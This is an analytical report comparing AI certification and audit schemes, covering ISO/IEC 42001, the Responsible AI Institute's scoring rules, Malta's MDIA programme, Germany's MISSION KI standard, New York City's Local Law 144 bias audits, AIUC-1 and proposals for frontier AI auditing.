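These accreditations give ISO/IEC 42001 a clear advantage over CertifAIEd, which appears to have no such outside check on its certifiers. Buyers still have to check that a certifier is accredited, since unaccredited firms sell certificates too. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, a Canadian certifier, warned about cheap offers from such firms, but they compete with his own.

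The scope of the certificate matters as much as who issued it. In November 2024 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate covering four services:

- Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models
- Amazon Q Business, an assistant for office work
- Amazon Textract, which extracts text from documents
- Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text

Amazon's first surveillance audit, a year after certification, produced no findings. A lender that built its model on Bedrock would have some evidence that Amazon manages Bedrock responsibly, but none about its own lending decisions.

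Loyalty Juggernaut, a US company that sells software for customer loyalty programmes, has a certificate from BSI for the management system behind its GRAVTY range of AI agents (Thailand Business News' *Loyalty Juggernaut Advances Responsible AI with ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026)). Aventra says its certificate has a wider scope, covering its operations, technology infrastructure and core business applications. It also tells clients that the certificate lets them skip months of vendor review. That claim goes too far, because although the certificate might reasonably shorten the questions about governance, clients would still have to examine a product to find out whether it is accurate or fair.

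### How the Responsible AI Institute scores a system

The Responsible AI Institute published its certification rules in June 2022. *The Responsible AI Certification Program Guidebook* (2022) divides the assessment into six dimensions:

| Dimension | What the auditor looks at |
|---|---|
| System operations | Fitness for purpose, data quality and the role of staff |
| Explainability and interpretability | Whether people know that AI was involved, understand the outcome and can appeal |
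| Accountability | Oversight, documentation and independent review |
| Consumer protection | Possible harm to individuals, privacy and openness about risks |
| Bias and fairness | Measures against bias, staff training and testing |
| Robustness | Performance on unusual cases, changes in the data and contingency plans |

*The Responsible AI Certification Program White Paper* (Responsible AI Institute, 2022) divides these dimensions into 20 subdimensions and 89 questions. Applicants must support their answers with documents. Each answer generally earns 0 ("needs improvement"), 1 ("satisfactory"), 3 ("good") or 5 ("excellent"). To pass, a system needs at least half of the available points in every dimension. Its overall percentage determines the level: certified from 50%, silver from 60%, gold from 70% and platinum from 80%.

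The pass mark is higher than the labels suggest. A system rated "satisfactory" on every question gets 20% and fails, while one rated "good" on every question gets 60% and a silver mark. However, strong answers can make up for weak ones in the same dimension. If the bias dimension had four questions, two scores of 5 and two of 0 would be enough.

The institute also calibrates the assessment to each use. It maps the harms that a type of system could cause, consults people who know the field, and then adds, changes or removes questions and adjusts the scoring. For automated lending, it worked with a financial institution for about a year. One risk they identified was that an opaque system could make it harder for customers to notice errors in the amount or price of a loan.

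The lender with the impact ratio of 0.70 would have to pass on bias, because every dimension has its own pass mark. This requirement is an improvement on CertifAIEd, where Vienna's email classifier earned the mark on accountability alone. But the published rules mostly reward the lender for testing properly and training its staff, and they set no maximum gap. The calibration for lending could include one. The Canadian pilot found the scheme needed clearer ranges for performance metrics, so such a limit was at least under consideration.

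Follow-up is fairly strict on paper. Certified systems must be recertified every year, and a system that fails loses its certificate for at least six months. The dispute rules are more generous to applicants, who win automatically if an audit firm takes more than 120 days to rule on a disputed result. A slow auditor could therefore turn a justified failure into a pass. The institute also trains and approves the auditors itself and calls them "accredited", but this is not accreditation by a national body.

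### The Canadian pilot

The pilot's test case was ATB Financial, an institution in Alberta with nearly 800,000 clients. EY assessed ATB's AI management against a draft of ISO/IEC 42001, while the Responsible AI Institute assessed one of ATB's AI systems.

The Standards Council of Canada arranged a before-and-after comparison for the management system. ATB completed the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores an algorithm's risks and the measures taken to reduce them. It then worked through the draft standard with EY and completed the questionnaire again. Its score for reducing risk went up, which the council took as a sign that certification may be linked to better risk management.

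The evidence for that link is weak. The pilot covered only one organisation, with nothing to compare it with, and a company that has just added safeguards will almost inevitably score higher on a questionnaire about them. EY also helped ATB towards compliance while assessing it, which the council acknowledged a certifier would not normally do. The pilot was more informative about practical problems. For example, an organisation might manage its older AI well and its generative AI badly, and nobody was sure how an auditor should grade that.

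ATB submitted a tool called Next Best Conversation, which suggests to staff what they might discuss with a customer, rather than a lending model. The institute adjusted the required scores because it considered the system low-risk. It calibrated the questions, removed or changed about five of the roughly 100, and reviewed and scored ATB's documents. The software company Fairly AI helped test some of the controls. The tool received a provisional certificate, according to the Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI*.

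That certificate was not independent, because the institute wrote the scheme and did the assessment itself without a formal auditor. Although the institute did not coach ATB during the pilot, ATB was a member and had already built up its responsible AI practice with the institute's support. The trial showed that a company could answer the questions, but not that an outside auditor would have given the same scores, or how the scheme would work for a system that decides who gets a loan.

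### After the pilot

Only one half of the experiment led to accreditation. In 2025 the council accredited MHM Advisory, not EY, as its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001. Sartoretto reports that the council used lessons from the pilot to accredit the firm while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft, then began moving the firm to the final rules.

The institute's scheme seems to have stalled. In June 2022 the council was reviewing the version for automated lending, and a joint review with US and UK accreditation bodies was due to follow. The Responsible AI Institute's *Accelerating Your Responsible AI Journey* later advertised the programme as "accredited", but no accreditation body appears to have announced that it approved the scheme.

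By 2026 the institute was promoting other products. Its RAISE Pathways programme awards badges to organisations for how they govern AI, so it is closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than to the 2022 scheme. Blackbaud, which makes software for non-profits, earned two badges at the lowest level, "foundation" (Blackbaud). A separate badge called TrustX covers individual systems and AI agents, but only members in the institute's large-enterprise and strategic-partner tiers can get it, according to the institute's *Verification Badges*.

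For TrustX, the Responsible AI Institute classifies a system's risk, decides which controls the system needs and checks the evidence that they work. The owner receives a score, a badge and a file of evidence for auditors. The institute says that regulators recognise the badge, but names none that do. TrustX is available for healthcare, while the version for financial services is still "coming soon", four years after the institute prepared its first certification programme for lending.

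## National schemes in Malta and Germany, and third-party AI audits

Malta's AI certification programme was backed by law, unlike the Responsible AI Institute's scheme, but it has ended. Germany planned a voluntary AI label in 2023 and has since produced a standard that companies can apply to themselves. New York City instead required employers to publish audit results, whether good or bad.

### Malta's state certificate

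Malta founded the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) in 2018, at first mainly to regulate blockchain and similar technology, according to Ganado Advocates' *Artificial Intelligence In Malta* (2025). The Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act, also from 2018, provides for voluntary certification of "innovative technology arrangements". In October 2019 the MDIA proposed extending this certification to AI and described the plan as the world's first national AI certification programme.

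The MDIA's consultation draft, *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019), set out two stages. In the first, the applicant submitted a "blueprint" that described the system's purpose, data, algorithms, limits and behaviour when something unexpected happened. If the system could compute its accuracy, the blueprint had to state it. The MDIA also checked the people behind the system, including anyone who owned more than 25% of the company. If satisfied, it issued a letter of intent.

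In the second stage, the applicant hired a systems auditor from the MDIA's register, and the MDIA confirmed that the auditor was competent to examine that system. The first five auditors on the register were PricewaterhouseCoopers, KPMG, BDO Technology Advisory, STIS Group and Fact Technologies, according to Business Today's *Malta Digital Innovation Authority certifies fifth systems auditor for innovative technologies*. The auditor gave an opinion on whether the system matched its blueprint and met the MDIA's standards. The MDIA then decided whether to issue a two-year certificate.

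A system that was not yet live, or had run for less than six months, needed only a "Type 1" audit at first. It needed a "Type 2" audit once it had run for six months, and then every year. BDO Malta explains that a Type 2 audit also examines whether controls work in practice over a period.

Each system needed a registered technical administrator, with built-in means to intervene if the system caused users a material loss or broke the law. The MDIA could relax this requirement where the technology made it impractical, but the certificate and the terms of service then had to disclose the exception. The owner also had to describe the system to users in English, and if the description and the code conflicted, the description prevailed.

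The draft also required an owner who wanted to alter audited software to have a systems auditor confirm that the last audit opinion still held, so that the certificate would continue to describe the system in use. This rule is stricter than anything IEEE has published for CertifAIEd, though it could be expensive for a company that updates its model every week.

On paper, Malta's scheme tested systems more deeply than CertifAIEd in some respects, because its auditors had to follow a live system over time and return each year. It compares less favourably on ethics because much of the audit tested the system against the applicant's own blueprint, so a lender that accurately described a crude model could pass that part. Applicants did, however, have to comply with Malta's ethical AI framework or justify any exceptions, and explain how they had considered matters such as bias and fairness.

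### What replaced it

It is unclear how many AI systems received the certificate, although the rules called for a public register. The OECD's database of AI policies lists the programme as "Inactive – initiative complete" (*AI Certification Programme*, 2025).

The legal basis for voluntary certification remains. MDIA's *Legislation* page still includes the regulations, and the authority still registers systems auditors and technical administrators. However, its *Recognitions* page, which describes what the authority currently offers, lists no separate certificate for AI.

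AI now falls under a general scheme for software. MDIA's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) announced plans for a "technology-neutral" framework, and the authority issued the guidelines in December 2023. The result, described in MDIA's *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework*, has four levels:

| Level | Assessment | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Self-assessment | Acknowledgment |
| 1 | Technology sandbox, a supervised setting for developing a system | Mark of credit |
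| 2 | Technology review | Mark of credit |
| 3 | Technology assurance | Certification |

An AI system can therefore still earn a Maltese certificate, but only at the top level. Applicants choose what the MDIA assesses them against. The framework's controls concern accountability, availability, confidentiality, integrity and privacy, which are mostly matters of information security. Fairness is not on that list, so CertifAIEd's bias suite goes further in that area.

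According to its *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025, the MDIA originally focused on certification and is now Malta's lead authority for the EU AI Act.

### Germany's standard without a label

acatech's *MISSION KI* (2023) announced in November 2023 that a consortium would develop quality standards for AI and use them to define a voluntary German label. acatech is Germany's national academy of science and engineering, and MISSION KI is a federal project that it led from May 2023 to December 2025. The €32.5 million budget also paid for work on data sharing and support for start-ups (acatech). Members of the consortium included the accounting firm PwC, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, the TÜV AI.Lab and VDE, an association for electrical and information technology.

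The partners presented the standard and an online testing portal in Berlin on 26 November 2025. The standard is for systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, especially those from start-ups and other small firms. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), the launch announcement, promises companies a test report but does not mention a label. The project ended a month later, so the label planned in 2023 does not seem to have been introduced.

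The standard covers six values: reliability, AI-specific cybersecurity, data quality and protection, non-discrimination, transparency, and human oversight. It breaks each value down into criteria, each criterion into indicators, and each indicator into "observables" that an assessor can check and grade from A (best) to D (requirement not met).

Take an online shop's chatbot. Transparency is one of the values, and external communication is one of its criteria. An indicator might be whether customers know they are dealing with AI, and an observable might be whether a notice appears before the conversation starts. (The last two are illustrations rather than quotations from the standard.)

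Before grading anything, the company analyses how much protection the use case needs. *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, gives the example of a system that optimises power distribution. Non-discrimination matters little there, but operators and regulators must be able to understand the system's decisions. Reliability applies to every use case.

The need for protection determines the grade a criterion requires, and a high need requires an A. The system must reach the required grade on every relevant criterion, so excellent cybersecurity cannot make up for poor treatment of minorities. This is clearer than CertifAIEd's aggregate score. The result applies only to the version assessed, and lapses if the company changes the system significantly or if its purpose or operating conditions change.

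The German scheme lets companies assess themselves and makes external validation optional. This is a weakness because a company that rates its own need for protection has an obvious reason to rate it low. A CertifAIEd applicant has a similar incentive during profiling, but must persuade an assessor and later a certifier. The OECD calls the German result a "plausibility check" and notes that it does not quantify the remaining risk.

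VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a paid service for companies that includes a workshop, continuous support and a report that VDE and the customer write together. The service could be useful to a small firm, but it is closer to consulting than to certification. VDE also helped write the standard.

MISSION KI places more emphasis on technical testing than CertifAIEd does, and its open-source portal gives companies access to testing tools. But MISSION KI does not require anyone independent to run the tests or look at the results, so a buyer who receives a report should first ask who did the grading. There is also little evidence that the standard is being used. The OECD's catalogue contains no use cases for it, though the catalogue relies on users to submit them.

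### TÜV SÜD's mark and the link to IEEE

TÜV SÜD, which issued Digicust's CertifAIEd certificate, also sells its own test mark for low-risk AI. The mark's first applications are driverless vehicles that move goods inside warehouses and factories, and software that controls automatic sliding doors to save energy. For each type of product, TÜV SÜD uses a test programme covering factors such as energy efficiency, robustness, data processing and functional safety.

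For a warehouse vehicle, TÜV SÜD's testing is probably more thorough than CertifAIEd's assessment. Establishing whether the vehicle stops when someone steps in front of it requires a track test, which a 150-page Case for Ethics cannot replace. The mark would be less useful for a hiring tool, because the factors TÜV SÜD names do not include fairness or accountability. Its announcement also gives no pass thresholds, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the tests are.

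The German work is also linked to CertifAIEd through Joint Specification V1.0, which IEEE announced on 21 November 2024. It combines CertifAIEd with VDE's earlier VDE SPEC 90012 and the framework of Positive AI, one of IEEE's partners in the project. The joint specification grades a system on six principles instead of giving a single pass or fail, so a buyer could see that a product was strong on security and weak on fairness, which a CertifAIEd mark does not show.

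IEEE stated that MISSION KI had used the joint specification in developing its standards. The OECD's entry lists three main sources for the German criteria: VDE SPEC 90012, a test catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, and criteria for AI cloud services from Germany's federal cybersecurity office. The joint specification is not among them. Both accounts can be true because the entry lists only the main sources, but CertifAIEd's influence on the German standard was probably modest and partly indirect.

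The partners planned an "AI Trust label" based on the joint specification. They passed the text to an IEEE working group, which is turning it into a formal standard, P8000.1. The group approved a first draft on 22 April 2026, according to IEEE. The draft adds accountability as a seventh principle and is meant to support a rating service and a certification programme. If IEEE adopts it, CertifAIEd's successor could be based on a consensus standard, whereas the current criteria are not.

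### Audits that report findings

A mark reduces an assessment to pass or fail, with the threshold set by the scheme owner, whereas an audit that reports findings leaves that judgement to the reader. The findings are more informative for anyone able to interpret them, and leniency is less profitable for the auditor, who does not award a pass. A company can also comply fully while publishing a terrible result.

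Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

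The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group, and the impact ratios between them. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (the "four-fifths rule"), but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could therefore publish an audit showing that its tool recommends women at 70% of the rate for men, and keep using the tool.

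Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, which can hide the gap that matters. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the ratio among the people it actually interviews is

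$$\frac{5/100}{15/100} \approx 0.33.$$

### What the New York audits found

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. Many employers published unflattering numbers that a certification mark would not have revealed, which is a point in the law's favour.

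The reported numbers are often unreliable. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, yet 54% of audits reported at least one that did. A few audits relied on artificial data, and in some of these the auditor had generated the tool's scores at random. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an audit on one company's website may contain little or no information about that company's own hiring.

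Missing data are a bigger problem, since 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If $n$ members of a group applied, the tool selected $s$ of them, and $x$ applicants did not state their group, then the group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}.$$

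Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6.

On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers recognise that this is too pessimistic, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on these issues, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

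In a New York audit, the auditor must calculate outcomes for each group and the employer must publish them, whereas a CertifAIEd applicant can keep its figures in a confidential file. The audit is less thorough than CertifAIEd in almost every other respect. It does not cover age or disability, and it does not examine why a gap between groups exists, whether anyone is responsible for fixing it, or whether candidates can understand a decision.

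### Who complies, and who checks

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the disclosures required by New York City's Local Law 144, and found that only 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices for candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in one of these ways, and outsiders cannot easily check.

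This discretion could reintroduce the adverse selection that Edelman found in privacy seals. An employer with bad results has more reason than others to decide that its tool falls outside the law. If many did so, the published audits would make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

DLA Piper reports that New York State's Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. When they made test calls to the city's hotline about automated hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

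New York's experience suggests that audits required by law are credible only if somebody also checks the auditors, as accreditation bodies do for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers.

### Audits of AI agents and frontier developers

AIUC-1 is a newer certification standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links certification to insurance. The assessment combines a review of the applicant's safeguards with technical tests designed to make the agent misbehave. This testing goes deeper than CertifAIEd's published process, which does not require an assessor to attack the product or even run it.

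Miles Brundage and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They want independent auditors to use confidential company information to verify what the leading AI developers say about safety and security. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" range from an audit of a particular system over a limited period to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. CertifAIEd offers little protection against deception, because applicants supply most of the evidence.

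On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to form internal safety teams (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards appear, it will be hard to tell whether the auditors are meant to test the models themselves or only review how the companies manage them.
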